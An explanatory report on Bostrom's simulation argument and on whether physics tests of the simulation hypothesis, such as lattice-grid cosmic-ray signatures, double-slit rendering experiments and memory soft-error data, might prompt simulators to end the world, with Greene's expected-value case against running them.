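# Could an experiment or a computation end a simulated world? The shutdown risk of probing physics

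## The simulation argument and the idea that a simulated world could be shut down

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that the world we observe is produced by a computer that someone else runs. Those who run it, whether human descendants, aliens or machines, are called the simulators, and the level of reality that nobody simulates is called base reality. The hypothesis is taken seriously today because of an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. The argument also raised the worry that, if our world is a program, the simulators could stop it and end the world along with everyone in it, which this report calls termination. They could also make milder changes, called alteration, such as repairing the world, rewinding it, editing its inhabitants' memories or limiting the computing power it may use. Several philosophers have since asked whether people inside a simulated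 world could cause either outcome by running an experiment that exposed the simulation or a computation that required too much computing power.

### Simulations with someone inside

Bostrom's argument requires simulated people who are conscious. Video games and social-science models already contain simulated people, but hardly anyone thinks they feel anything. The argument therefore rests on substrate independence, the assumption that having a mind depends on a system's computational structure, so a computer with the right structure could have the same experiences as a brain. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (Greene, 2018) reports that most philosophers of mind accept this assumption. Greene adds that simulated people could behave as real people would only if the processes driving them closely matched those of a human mind. If substrate independence is true, that match would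 be enough to make them conscious.

In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Bradford Saad (2023) estimates a roughly 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided technological progress does not halt in the next century. He finds it unclear whether any existing kind of computer could run them. If simulated people cannot be conscious, then anyone who is conscious can rule out being simulated, and the simulation argument fails.

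Simulators would not need to compute every atom of the world around the inhabitants. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, compares the task to video games, which draw only what a player can see, and expects simulators to fill in small or distant details only when somebody looks (on-demand rendering). That leaves mostly the brains to compute in full, and even they seem to need only a small share of the computing power available at the physical limits of technology. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, repeat an estimate from the 2003 paper that a mature civilization with a single planet's resources could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second, using less than a millionth of its processing power.

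The simulations at issue are ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilization simulates its own history, or variations on it, in enough detail for the people inside to be conscious. A civilization might run them for research. In Greene's example, a historian who wants to know what caused the First World War could vary the starting conditions and watch what follows. The historian would need a great many runs to see which outcomes recur, while a civilization that only wanted entertainment could run just a few. So if research simulations ever become possible, there may be very many of them.

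### Three alternatives and a formula

Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

1. Nearly all civilizations at our level die out before they reach a "posthuman" stage, meaning roughly a stage at which they have built the technologies we can already see to be physically possible, powerful simulations among them.
2. Nearly all civilizations that do reach that stage run no significant number of ancestor simulations, whether from lack of interest, on moral grounds or for some other reason.
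3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The reasoning is a headcount. Let p be the share of civilizations at our level that reach the posthuman stage, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those goes on to run, counting the ones that run none. Suppose there are C civilizations, and H people live in each before the posthuman stage. Then C × H people live unsimulated lives of roughly our kind. The p × C civilizations that reach the stage run N simulations apiece, each with another H people in it, so simulated people number p × C × N × H. Divide the simulated by the total, and both C and H cancel:

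f = pN / (pN + 1)

Here f is the share of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated.

If 1% of civilizations reach the posthuman stage (p = 0.01) and run an average of 1,000 simulations each (N = 1,000), then pN is 10 and f is 10/11, or about 0.91. About nine in ten people like us are simulated, even though 99% of civilizations never simulate anyone. If p stays at 0.01 but only one posthuman civilization in a thousand runs a simulation, and runs just one, then N is 0.001, pN is 0.00001, and about one person in 100,000 is simulated. With N that low, f would be only about 0.001 even if every civilization reached the posthuman stage.

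For f to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, pN must lie between about 0.11 and 9. If simulations take as little computation as the estimates suggest, N could be in the billions, and if nobody wants to run them, it could be zero. It would be something of a coincidence for pN to fall in that narrow range, so f is more likely to be close to 0 or 1. This is why Bostrom's conclusion is a list of alternatives. Extinction would make p tiny, unwillingness to run simulations would make N tiny, and if neither happens, f is close to 1.

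To get from f to a belief about ourselves, we need one more premise, which Bostrom calls the bland indifference principle. If a fraction f of the people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no evidence about whether you are one of them, then your confidence that you are simulated should equal f. The principle is bland because it requires so little. As Saad explains, it divides belief evenly only among the observers like us who exist on a given picture of the world. Dividing belief evenly among rival pictures of the world would be a much stronger rule, which faces serious objections. The principle is vague about who counts as "like us", and Saad allows that this may be a matter of degree.

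A common reply is that we might live before the simulations exist, since somebody has to. Bostrom and the podcaster Joe Rogan spent the second half of a long conversation on this in 2019. Bostrom answers that people in ancestor simulations also think they live before anyone has built such simulations. If everyone who could think this, simulated or not, concludes that they are early, almost all of them are wrong.

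The formula had a flaw that went unnoticed for eight years. H cancels only if the civilizations that run simulations had about as many people in their early history as the civilizations that do not. Suppose a universe has two civilizations. One dies out after a trillion people have lived in it. The other reaches the posthuman stage after only a billion, and then runs ten simulations of its history. With p = 0.5 and N = 10, the formula gives a simulated fraction of 0.83, but only 10 billion of the 1,011 billion people are simulated, about 1%.

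Bostrom and Kulczycki, who found the problem, offer two independent repairs. The first assumes that the two kinds of civilization do not differ in population by an astronomical factor, and their worked version allows a factor of up to a million. This assumption is weak. If simulating civilizations typically had 100 billion people before the posthuman stage, the others would need more than 100 million billion on average to violate it, which would take some 100 million years with a steady 20 billion alive. The second repair uses what we know about our place in history. They rank people by how close their births fall to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor. In any history that contains such a processor and enough people, exactly one person holds the billionth place, however many others live later, so a long-lived civilization that never simulates anyone cannot dominate the count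 just by being large. Both repairs assume a finite universe. In an infinite one the totals have no defined ratio, and Bostrom would compare densities of observers instead.

### Descartes, and how much to believe

René Descartes imagined a demon that feeds a thinker false experiences, and later philosophers replaced the demon with a scientist who keeps a brain in a vat. Such arguments start from a bare possibility and challenge the thinker to rule it out. Bostrom instead assumes that our ordinary beliefs about the world, including the future of computing, are mostly true, and argues that they commit us to one of the three alternatives. His argument depends on the proportion of minds that are simulated, since a handful of brains in vats in a vast universe would give nobody much reason to fear being one.

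Greene, following the philosopher David Chalmers, adds that most everyday beliefs would still be true if the simulation hypothesis were correct. People in a simulated world would still have hands, made of bits. On this view, the hypothesis is about what the world is made of and where it came from, and empirical evidence can count for or against it. Some critics object that a simulated person could not trust the evidence the argument starts from.

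One can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis by holding that extinction or unwillingness is the true alternative. In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number, partly because it would suggest a precision that nobody has. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, published in *Analysis*, cites earlier figures of about 20% from Bostrom in 2005 and roughly 25% from Chalmers in 2022. Greene interprets Bostrom's earlier advice to split one's confidence among the three alternatives as giving each about a one-in-three chance. These figures are roughly the probability that f is close to 1, not estimates of f itself. Bostrom also remarks that many people find it obvious which alternative is true but disagree about which one it is.

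*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues that the fear of termination justifies lower figures. A civilization that cannot be sure it lives in base reality has a self-preservation motive not to start simulations that might overtax whoever is simulating it. If enough civilizations reason this way, N is near zero and the hypothesis loses most of its support.

### Where the fear of a shutdown came from

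The worry that a simulation could be shut down appeared in print before the simulation argument, which was still circulating as a draft. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) surveyed the ways humanity could go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential, and listed the sudden disasters in rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a simulation third, followed by a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field). Accidents at particle accelerators came eighth.

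The ranking deserves little weight, since Bostrom offered it as a basis for discussion and the entry on shutdown is two paragraphs long. Bostrom wrote that until somebody refuted the simulation argument, it would be "intellectually dishonest" to leave shutdown off the list. The paper's notion of risk also allows for such a case, because it requires only that people cannot rule out the disaster given what they know. For example, Bostrom counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because there was some concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere, even though we now know that it could not have done so.

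Bostrom also noted that simulators might decide to end the simulation because of our own actions or because of outside causes. If the cause lies entirely with the simulators, we can't prevent the shutdown. Saad points out that the risk would still matter for planning, because a small constant chance of shutdown each year makes the distant future count for less. At one in a thousand a year, for instance, the world has about a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years. Shutdowns that follow from our own actions raise a more practical question, since people could refrain from those actions.

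In his 2003 paper, Bostrom gave one reason simulators might shut down a world. While discussing whether simulated civilizations might run simulations of their own, he remarked that simulating even one posthuman civilization could take too much computing power, in which case we should expect the simulators to end our world just as we are about to become posthuman. In a 2007 New York Times column, John Tierney joked that the world would stop and a screen somewhere would show an insufficient-memory message, or perhaps just "Game Over". Greene quotes the column at length.

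If simulators tended to shut down certain kinds of worlds, our survival could be evidence about whether we are simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki imagine that we had reason to believe two things: that civilizations which ever build ancestor simulations do so within a year of their first one-megahertz processor, and that they shut down any simulated civilization that has not done the same within a few years. Our survival for decades after our first such processor would then count against our being simulated. They know of no reason to believe in such a policy, and without some idea of what simulators are likely to do, our survival is little evidence either way.

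For years after 2002, works on catastrophic risk discussed the worry only briefly. Greene's paper, published online in November 2018, analyzed it at full length. Physicists had by then proposed observations that might reveal whether the world is simulated. Greene argued that a positive result could be fatal, because researchers may have no further use for a simulation whose inhabitants have found out that they are in one. Greene (2019) repeated the warning in a New York Times article, *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation? Let's Not Find Out*.

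Saad has since collected a longer list of possible triggers, including moral objections to the suffering in a simulation, a loss of interest, a game reaching its victory condition and the arrival of a superintelligence that the simulators would rather not run. Four routes to termination or alteration begin with something that people inside the world might do or encounter. They might discover that their world is simulated. Their experiments and computations might require more computing power than the simulators are willing to supply. They might start simulations of their own (nested simulations), which the computers in base reality would ultimately have to run. Or they might encounter a software fault, which the simulators could patch, undo by restarting the world from an earlier saved state, or treat as a reason to end the simulation.

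## Physics experiments proposed as tests of whether the world is simulated

The inhabitants of a simulated world could discover by experiment that it was simulated only if the simulation left a trace they could measure. Since 2012, physicists and computer scientists have proposed several simulation tests, meaning experiments or observations intended to show whether our world is simulated. Each test relies on a guess about how the simulators do their computing.

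### A grid beneath space

In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what people could notice if they lived in a simulation that ran on a grid of points, as some physics simulations already do. The equations of the strong nuclear force, which holds protons and neutrons together, are too hard to solve by hand, so physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid and compute the force's fields at each point. This method is called lattice QCD. In 2012 the grids were a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ m, roughly the size of a proton), with points about a tenth of a femtometre apart. If computing power kept growing, the same method might one day simulate a cell or a person.

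A grid has preferred directions. On a cubic grid, neighbouring points are a distance b apart along the axes but √3 × b apart along the diagonal of a cube, so a wave travelling along an axis meets the points at different intervals from a wave travelling diagonally. This difference barely affects waves much longer than b, but it does affect waves only a few grid steps long. In quantum physics a shorter wavelength means a higher momentum, so the most energetic particles should show the effect first.

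The size of the effect follows from the grid's version of the relation between energy and momentum. For a massless particle such as a photon, relativity gives E² = k², where E is energy, k is momentum, and the units make the speed of light equal to 1. Expanding Beane and colleagues' grid formula for small b gives

E² ≈ k² − (b²/12)(k⁴ + k_x⁴ + k_y⁴ + k_z⁴)

where k_x, k_y and k_z are the components of the momentum along the three axes. For motion along an axis this comes to k²(1 − b²k²/6), and for motion along the diagonal to k²(1 − b²k²/9). Two photons with the same momentum therefore have different energies if they travel in different directions, which breaks rotational symmetry, the principle that the laws of physics are the same in every direction. When bk is 0.1, the energies differ by about 0.03%. When bk is 0.001, the difference is ten thousand times smaller.

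Most physicists have had little interest in a grid-like space, partly because quantum effects tend to amplify the asymmetries that a grid creates between directions. Many grid theories need a large number of fine-tuned constants to keep these asymmetries below the level that experiments have already ruled out. Beane and colleagues reply that the grids of lattice QCD treat time like a fourth dimension of space, and that the symmetry of this four-dimensional grid prevents the worst of the amplification.

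### What the grid would do to a muon

Beane and colleagues assumed that early simulations of universes would resemble early lattice QCD and use the available method that needs the least computation. The most direct way to put a particle like the electron on a grid produces spurious copies of it. The standard fix is to add a term to the action, the formula from which a theory's equations of motion follow. The result, called the Wilson action, removes the copies but introduces an error proportional to the grid spacing b. Lattice physicists can cancel this error with a further term, and an action without that correction is called "unimproved".

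The uncorrected error acts like a little extra magnetism. Electrons and muons, which are like electrons but about 207 times heavier, behave as tiny magnets whose strength depends on a number g, slightly larger than 2. On an unimproved grid, g/2 rises by roughly the particle's mass times the grid spacing b, so it rises more for the muon than for the electron. Physicists also use the electron's g to work out the strength of electromagnetism, which they need to predict the muon's g. The prediction therefore includes the electron's shift, and the net discrepancy for the muon is about (m_μ − m_e) × b, where m_μ and m_e are the muon and electron masses.

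In 2012 the measured value of g/2 for the muon was 1.00116592089, and the predicted value was 1.00116591802. If the grid caused the whole gap of 2.87 × 10⁻⁹, dividing the mass difference of 0.105 GeV by the gap puts 1/b at roughly 3.6 × 10⁷ GeV. (A GeV is a unit of energy, roughly equivalent to the mass of a proton.) Beane and colleagues treated this as a limit, not as evidence of a grid, because undiscovered particles could also produce a gap. A stricter limit came from two independent measurements of the strength of electromagnetism, one using the electron's magnetism and the other the recoil of rubidium atoms. They agreed within their errors, which requires 1/b to exceed about 4 × 10⁸ GeV.

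Both limits would be much weaker if the simulators corrected the action. Beane and colleagues concede that the correction is easy and that probably only the earliest universe simulations would lack it.

### Cosmic rays

The limit from cosmic rays still holds after the correction, because it depends on the grid having a shortest wavelength. A grid cannot carry waves shorter than twice its spacing b, so no particle on it can have an energy much above 1/b. Cosmic rays, mostly protons and heavier nuclei, reach Earth with energies of up to around 10¹¹ GeV. If they travel on a grid, 1/b must be at least about that large.

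To turn this into a length, we multiply by ħc, the product of the reduced Planck constant and the speed of light, which is 1.97 × 10⁻¹⁶ GeV·m:

b ≲ (1.97 × 10⁻¹⁶ GeV·m) / (10¹¹ GeV) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁷ m

This limit is the strongest because the distortions grow with energy, and cosmic rays are the most energetic particles observed. Measurements of atoms are not sensitive enough to be useful here. A grid with 1/b at 10⁸ GeV would shift the energy levels of hydrogen by only about 10⁻²⁶ electronvolts, far too little to measure.

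The number of cosmic rays falls steeply near the top of the energy range. Physicists expected this without any grid, because very energetic protons lose energy when they collide with photons of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. A cutoff is therefore no evidence of a simulation. Beane and colleagues looked to the arrival directions instead. If the grid causes the cutoff, the arrival directions of the most energetic rays should show cubic symmetry, meaning that their pattern would look the same after a quarter turn about any of three perpendicular axes fixed in the sky.

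The cubic pattern matters because uneven arrival directions of cosmic rays would not by themselves be evidence of a simulation. The sources of cosmic rays are not spread evenly, and magnetic fields bend the rays on their way, so a single bright patch or a one-sided excess would have more ordinary explanations. Even a real breakdown of rotational symmetry could come from a field that fills space and points in one direction.

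Nobody has reported such a pattern. In the 2020 Scientific American article *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, Davoudi said that telescopes had not yet detected any deviation from rotational symmetry. She added that a deviation would not be unequivocal evidence of a simulation, because base reality might have its own grid.

The null result does not rule out a grid with spacing between the limit and the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect gravity and quantum mechanics to both matter. The Planck length is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m, around a hundred million times smaller than the limit. More years of cosmic-ray data are unlikely to narrow this range much, because the particles that could reveal a finer grid lose energy in collisions with the microwave background.

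### Catching the program in the act of rendering

A program that uses on-demand rendering does not need a uniform grid across the universe. Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017) designed tests for that kind of program in *On testing the simulation theory*. They assume that the simulating system has limited resources and settles the outcome of an event only when information about it becomes available to a conscious observer. On this view, a detector is part of the simulated environment, so a detection alone need not settle the outcome.

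Campbell and colleagues base their designs on the double-slit experiment. If physicists send photons one at a time through a barrier with two slits, the hits on a screen behind it gradually form light and dark bands, as though each photon had passed through both slits as a wave. If a detector registers which slit each photon takes (the "which-way" data), the bands vanish. Standard quantum theory attributes this to the physical trace that the photon leaves in the detector, whether or not anyone can read it. Campbell and colleagues conjecture that the result depends instead on whether the data are available when somebody looks at the screen.

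In the simplest test, the experimenters leave the slit detectors on but unplug the cable to the recorder. Quantum theory predicts no bands, so bands would support the conjecture. In another version, the experimenters save the screen hits and the which-way data on separate flash drives, repeat this many times, and destroy half of the which-way drives at random before looking at the screen data. The result would support the conjecture if bands appear only in the runs whose which-way drive was destroyed.

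A third design uses pairs of entangled photons, whose properties are linked. The first photon of each pair hits the screen. The second carries the which-way information and later meets a beam splitter, a partly reflecting mirror that sends it at random either to a detector that preserves the information or along a path that erases it. Campbell and colleagues reason that if photons with erased partners form bands, the first photon's position x gives odds on what will happen to the second. With a for the distance between neighbouring bright bands, the probability that the which-way information survives would be

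P = 1 / (1 + 2cos²(πx/a))

P is 1 at the centre of a dark band and 1/3 at the centre of a bright band, so a microprocessor could predict a supposedly random event before it happened. Standard quantum theory instead gives P = 1/2 everywhere. The photons with erased partners fall into two groups, and the bright bands of one group lie on the dark bands of the other, so together they show no bands. The bands appear only when the experimenter sorts the hits using the partners' records.

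Campbell and colleagues also describe a thought experiment that they think must produce a strange result whatever happens. The experimenter sees where the first photon lands and then has about half a minute to decide, with a switch, whether to keep or erase the which-way data. Suppose the hits form bands only if the experimenter erases the data. The experimenter could then keep the data whenever a hit falls where a bright band would be and erase them otherwise. The probabilities of all possible hits would add up to less than one, which is impossible.

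The contradiction is sound, but the conclusion does not follow. Campbell and colleagues assume that the screen shows bands when the experimenter erases all the which-way data. Quantum theory predicts no bands on the unsorted screen, however the switch is set. Under their scheme, this ordinary outcome would count as a discontinuity in the rendering of reality.

The 2017 paper reports no results. IFLScience covered a Kickstarter campaign to fund tests of this kind, and Owhadi told Scientific American in 2020 that the designs were "just conjectures". A positive result would contradict quantum theory, but the simulation hypothesis would not be the only possible explanation. The physicist Eugene Wigner once proposed that consciousness makes quantum outcomes definite, and Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that their view overlaps with his.

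### Errors in the simulators' memory

Another approach looks for faults in the simulators' hardware. Computer memory suffers from soft errors, in which a stray particle changes a stored bit without damaging the chip. Alexander (2018), in *A Type of Simulation Which Some Experimental Evidence Suggests We Don’t Live*, considers a simulation in which the simulators' computer stores each bit of our computers' memory as a single bit of its own. A particle in the simulators' world could then flip one of our bits. Putting our computer in a rock vault would block simulated particles but would not shield the simulators' computer, so some errors should persist in even the best vault.

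Alexander reinterpreted existing measurements and ran no experiment himself. The measurements came from *Field testing for cosmic ray soft errors in semiconductor memories* (1996), by O'Gorman, Ross and colleagues, IBM engineers who wanted to know how much cosmic rays contributed to memory failures. They ran 864 memory modules for 4,671 hours on the second floor of a building and recorded 24 errors. They then ran them for 5,863 hours in a vault under about 20 metres of rock and recorded none. At the earlier rate, they would have recorded about 30.

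Finding zero errors in a finite time doesn't rule out a low error rate. O'Gorman and colleagues put the underground rate below 450 failures per billion chip-hours, with 90% confidence, compared with 5,950 above ground. Errors from outside the simulation could therefore have caused up to about 8% of the failures above ground without contradicting the data. Simulators who used error correction, as human engineers do, might suffer far fewer errors. Alexander acknowledges that the result is narrow. It counts only against simulations that match our memory bits to the simulators' own, let particles from outside the simulation corrupt them, and don't let simulated shielding affect the corruption.

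Errors in the vault would have been hard to interpret too. IBM ran a different chip underground at its normal voltage for nine months without an error. When the engineers lowered the voltage to make the chip more sensitive, errors appeared, which they traced to radioactive impurities in the chip. Alexander points out that persistent errors might always come from an overlooked source inside our own world.

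### The "proof" that we are not simulated

*Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem* (Ringel and Kovrizhin, 2017) concerns a technical limit on one computing method, but in October 2017 many news outlets reported that physicists had disproved the simulation hypothesis. The method, quantum Monte Carlo, estimates the properties of a quantum system by random sampling. Sampling requires probabilities, but for many systems the formulas produce negative or complex numbers instead, which physicists call the sign problem.

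Ringel and Kovrizhin argued that for certain systems no local change of variables can make all the sampling weights real and non-negative. One example is a state of matter in the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which disturbances run around the edge of a material in one direction only. If all the weights were real and non-negative, each disturbance would need a mirror image running the other way along the same edge, and no such mirror image exists. Ringel and Kovrizhin left open whether non-local methods could succeed, and they made no claim in their paper about whether the universe is simulated.

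Genetic Literacy Project's *Matrix phobia?* (2017) reposted part of an article headed "Physicists find we're not living in a computer simulation". According to the article, the researchers had calculated that storing information about a couple of hundred electrons would take more atoms than the universe contains. This resembles the textbook fact that a complete description of n two-state quantum particles generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 266 particles, that is about 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The limit applies to a brute-force description stored on a computer built from our own universe's atoms.

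In *Because you asked*, a blog post from the same week, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave four reasons why the paper does not support the headlines, each sufficient by itself. The result covers only one family of algorithms, and nobody has proved that every classical algorithm must fail. Simulators could use a quantum computer. Even on a classical computer, they could spend a trillion years computing each second of our experience, and we would not notice.

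### Why failure to find anything proves little

In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom objects to this whole style of test. He has in mind superintelligent simulators, who would have little reason to use a crude grid when human physicists already know how to suppress its side effects. He also calls a uniform grid over the entire observable universe "wildly computationally profligate". The simulators would more likely generate convincing impressions for the inhabitants from a rough model of their surroundings. If an experiment threatened to expose them, they could alter the instrument's reading, the data file or the experimenter's memory.

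Beane and colleagues claimed that a simulator with finite resources must use a finite grid spacing, so discovering the simulation is always possible in principle. This holds if the simulator computes the physics everywhere on a grid, but not if it fabricates appearances. Bostrom's objection assumes that the simulators are very capable and inclined to hide, but careless or indifferent ones might leave traces.

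The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder doubts that fabrication would be so easy. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports that she asks what program could recognize conscious observers, anticipate what they will examine and fill in the details without an inconsistency. She also argues that attempts to reproduce the laws of nature by algorithm usually conflict with the symmetries of relativity, and that physicists have looked for violations of those symmetries and found none. Bostrom answers that superintelligent software could do the job and patch its mistakes. Nobody knows how to write that software, but this is weak evidence about what a far more advanced civilization could do.

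A clear signal from these tests could therefore make the simulation hypothesis much more probable, but failing to find one could not refute it. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a probability of 20% and thinks that 1% of simulations would produce the cosmic-ray pattern. If the pattern does not appear, the probability falls only to about 19.8%, because nearly all simulations would lack the pattern too. If it does appear, the probability rises to about 96% if the pattern had a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in an unsimulated world, but only to about 71% if that chance was one in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance remains as long as most simulations would leave no detectable trace.

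The astronomer David Kipping has asked, in Scientific American, how an unfalsifiable claim could count as science. Particular versions of the simulation hypothesis can be falsified, as Alexander's exercise shows, but refuting one leaves the others standing. Other evidence can still lower the probability of the general claim. Bostrom's example is the discovery of a technological hazard that destroys practically every advanced civilization, which would leave few simulators. As evidence for the hypothesis, he imagines a window popping up in front of someone with a message that they live in a simulation and a link for more information. No equally direct observation could establish that we live in base reality, since simulators could reproduce whatever we saw.

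Bostrom suggests that if a decisive physics test existed, it might be wiser not to run it, given Greene's argument that a positive result could lead the simulators to shut the world down. He finds it fortunate that such a test seems so hard to design. He is equally wary of attempts to "hack the simulation", which he compares to banging two rocks together to set off a nuclear explosion, an act that is foolish if it cannot work and more foolish if it can.

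### Watching the world and provoking it

Whether a test could be dangerous depends partly on what the experimenters do. The cosmic-ray test is passive, because the rays strike the atmosphere whether or not anybody counts them. Alexander's test was even more passive, because he only reread old data. Beane and colleagues analysed existing measurements, and IBM was trying to build reliable memory, although *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) describes both tests as physical experiments performed to find out whether we are simulated.

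Active tests create conditions that might not otherwise arise. Campbell and colleagues want to set up a situation in which the program cannot both stay consistent and stay hidden. In the comments under his post, Aaronson says that a large quantum computer would test whether a classical computer is simulating our world with rough approximations of quantum mechanics. He expects the quantum computer to work, which would refute that version of the hypothesis. Neukart and colleagues propose building simulated universes that contain further simulations and studying how the chain behaves. Another Scientific American article calls an attempt to crash the system "the neatest test of the hypothesis" but concedes that this sounds ill-advised.

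The physical event itself could be dangerous, for example if simulating it takes too much computing power or triggers a fault. Passive tests add no such events. An active test adds little risk if nature already does the same thing on a larger scale, as when cosmic rays produce collisions like those in particle accelerators. A large quantum computer or a simulated universe may have no natural counterpart, so the world's long survival is less reassuring about those.

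The danger could instead come from measurement. If the simulation renders details only when someone observes them, a cosmic ray that nobody detects may take almost no computation, but when a telescope detects one, the program would have to compute where and how it arrived. Billions of years of unobserved cosmic rays would then be no evidence that observing them is safe, and a passive test would carry some of the risk.

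Finally, the simulators might react to what the inhabitants know. IBM's modules sat in their vault in the early 1990s, and Alexander drew his conclusion about simulations in 2018 without any new event or measurement. If the old data had pointed the other way, the discovery would have come from analysis alone. Turchin and colleagues think that an undeniable glitch could lead to termination, while philosophical speculation would not. They consider even the glitch an unlikely trigger, because the simulators could rewind and correct it. If the simulators do react to knowledge, a ban on new experiments would not be enough to prevent discovery, since the revealing measurement might already be in an archive.

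## Whether discovering the simulation would lead to its end

The simulators would have a reason to care what we know if our ignorance were part of their experiment. In the New York Times, Greene compares a research simulation to a drug trial, which becomes pointless and has to be cancelled if patients find out whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. In a real trial, researchers can often continue after one or two patients find out by leaving them out of the analysis. But in a study made of simulated worlds, each world is a single data point, so leaving it out means discarding the run.

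### From a discovery to a shutdown

Greene argues for this at length in the 2018 paper. In outline:

1. If our world is simulated, there is a serious chance that it is a research simulation, which the simulators run to study the history of an unsimulated civilization.
2. Such a study takes a great many runs. They differ in the conditions under study and otherwise follow a course that an unsimulated world could have taken.
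3. People who proved that they were simulated would have found something that nobody in base reality could find, and their history would diverge from the history under study.
4. The divergence would make the data from that run unreliable.
5. The researchers would stop the run, and everyone in it would cease to exist.

Greene infers the simulators' likely purpose from the fact that people now want simulations for both research and entertainment. Since research takes far more runs, he thinks we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in one made for entertainment. The economist Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, also reasoned from present habits, but guessed that perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations would be for stories and role-playing. One of his examples is a customer who wants to play a famous film actor at a party at the turn of the millennium.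 A single customer needs few runs, but there could be billions of customers, so the number of runs per project doesn't tell us which kind of simulation is more common. The simulators' purpose affects the risk of shutdown, because Greene allows that those who wanted entertainment might tolerate a discovery.

Discovering the simulation would damage its data by spoiling the comparison that researchers want to make. Suppose they vary the course of a world war to see how political systems develop afterwards. If people in one run also learn that they are simulated, that run contains a second large change, and the researchers can no longer tell which change produced the result. They could try to restore everyone's ignorance by editing minds or physical laws, but those edits would also change the history under study. Greene adds that programmers today usually stop and restart a faulty program because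 this is simpler and safer than having it modify itself, though he grants that advanced programmers might work differently. He also makes an exception for simulations designed to study what people do when they find out.

The warning about experiments does not apply to philosophical argument. People in base reality can also think of the simulation argument and accept its conclusion, so a simulated world whose philosophers do the same does not differ from base reality in this respect. Bostrom, who shares Greene's view of experiments, agrees. In 2001, Hanson had suggested that simulations might tend to end once enough of their inhabitants became confident that they were simulated. But he added that if many people in the simulators' own history had thought this likely, a similar number in a simulation should be all right, and too few might even be a problem. Turchin and colleagues point out that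 people had discussed the idea for about 20 years without the world ending. They consider this rather weak evidence that the simulators tolerate such discussion, because even if most worlds that had it were ended, we would have to be in one that survived.

### Russian roulette and the collider

Suppose you don't know whether a revolver is loaded, and you decide to find out by playing one round of Russian roulette. A click, which Greene calls the "boring" result, is weak evidence that the gun is empty. If you started with a 50% chance that one of its six chambers held a bullet, a click lowers that chance only to about 45%. If the gun fires, which is the "shocking" result, you have proof that it was loaded, but you die. It would be irrational to test the gun this way unless you placed an enormous value on hearing a click.

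Greene thinks simulation tests are similar. A test that finds nothing is only very weak evidence that we live in base reality. A test that finds an anomaly would show that we are simulated, whether the anomaly was a real feature of our simulated world or an illusion the program planted. That last claim is too strong, because an instrument error or unfamiliar physics could also produce an anomaly in base reality. But a strong enough anomaly might still convince people that they are simulated, and their belief is what would change the course of history.

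The comparison with firing a loaded revolver at one's own head fails in one respect, because a successful simulation test does nothing until a simulator, or a program that a simulator wrote, responds to it. Greene's argument therefore depends on a guess about someone else's decision, and most objections to the argument concern that guess.

Greene argues that even a doubtful guess should worry us, because it is irrational to run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. He calls this the scientific-conduct premise. Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva began operating, a safety study concluded that the particle accelerator's collisions posed no threat. Greene thinks that if the study had found a 1% chance of a giant implosion, or even a 0.001% chance, continuing the work would have required extreme rewards and proof from the physicists that no safer research could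 bring similar benefits.

Greene imagines a proposal for a collider experiment that will probably find nothing of interest but may annihilate the universe if it succeeds. Nobody would approve it. He suspects that people judge simulation tests more leniently because the idea sounds like science fiction. The physicists who propose the tests don't have that excuse, since they presumably take the hypothesis seriously enough to think it worth testing.

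### The expected value of a test

A short formula captures the reasoning:

expected value = s d (K − tL) + (1 − s d) B

Here s is our credence that the world is simulated, and d is the chance that the test detects the simulation if there is one, so s × d is the chance of the shocking result. K is the value of knowing, L is the loss if the world ends, and t is the chance of termination that the discovery adds to any existing chance. B is the value of the boring result, and not testing has a value of zero. The formula leaves out false alarms, which could not lead to termination in base reality, and any chance that the test crashes the program.

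Greene's claim about null results means that B is close to zero. The second term then disappears, leaving s d (K − tL). Since s and d are both positive, they don't affect the sign. The test is therefore worth running if and only if K is greater than tL, whether the simulation hypothesis has a probability of 50% or one in a billion.

If the world is not simulated, a test of whether it is brings neither benefit nor harm. A lower probability that we are in a simulation therefore reduces the test's expected benefit and expected danger by the same factor, so a low probability doesn't justify a test whose only purpose is to find out.

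Suppose that s is 0.2, d is 0.01, t is 0.001, K is 1 and L is 1,000,000, so that termination is a million times as bad as the knowledge is good. Then K − tL is 1 − 1,000, or −999, and the expected value is 0.2 × 0.01 × (−999), or about −2. If s is only 0.001, the expected value is still negative, at about −0.01. The test breaks even when t equals K/L, which here is one in a million.

With a modest value for B, the sign of the expected value again depends on the credence s. Suppose a null result is worth 0.1 because the search also teaches us something about cosmic rays. The expected value is still about −1.9 when s is 0.2, but it is about +0.09 when s is 0.001, and the break-even credence is roughly 1%. Defenders of a test should count towards B only what the search for signs of a grid adds, because astronomers could collect the same data without it.

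The same numbers lead to a different conclusion under the scientific-conduct premise, which concerns the overall chance that the experiment destroys us. That chance is s × d × t, or two in a million in the original example, a fifth of the smallest figure Greene mentions for the collider. Someone could reasonably call it exceedingly improbable and allow the test, so here a low credence in the simulation hypothesis does help the case for testing. The expected value is still negative because the test offers so little in return. Greene's comparison of K with tL is therefore a stronger argument than his appeal to scientific custom.

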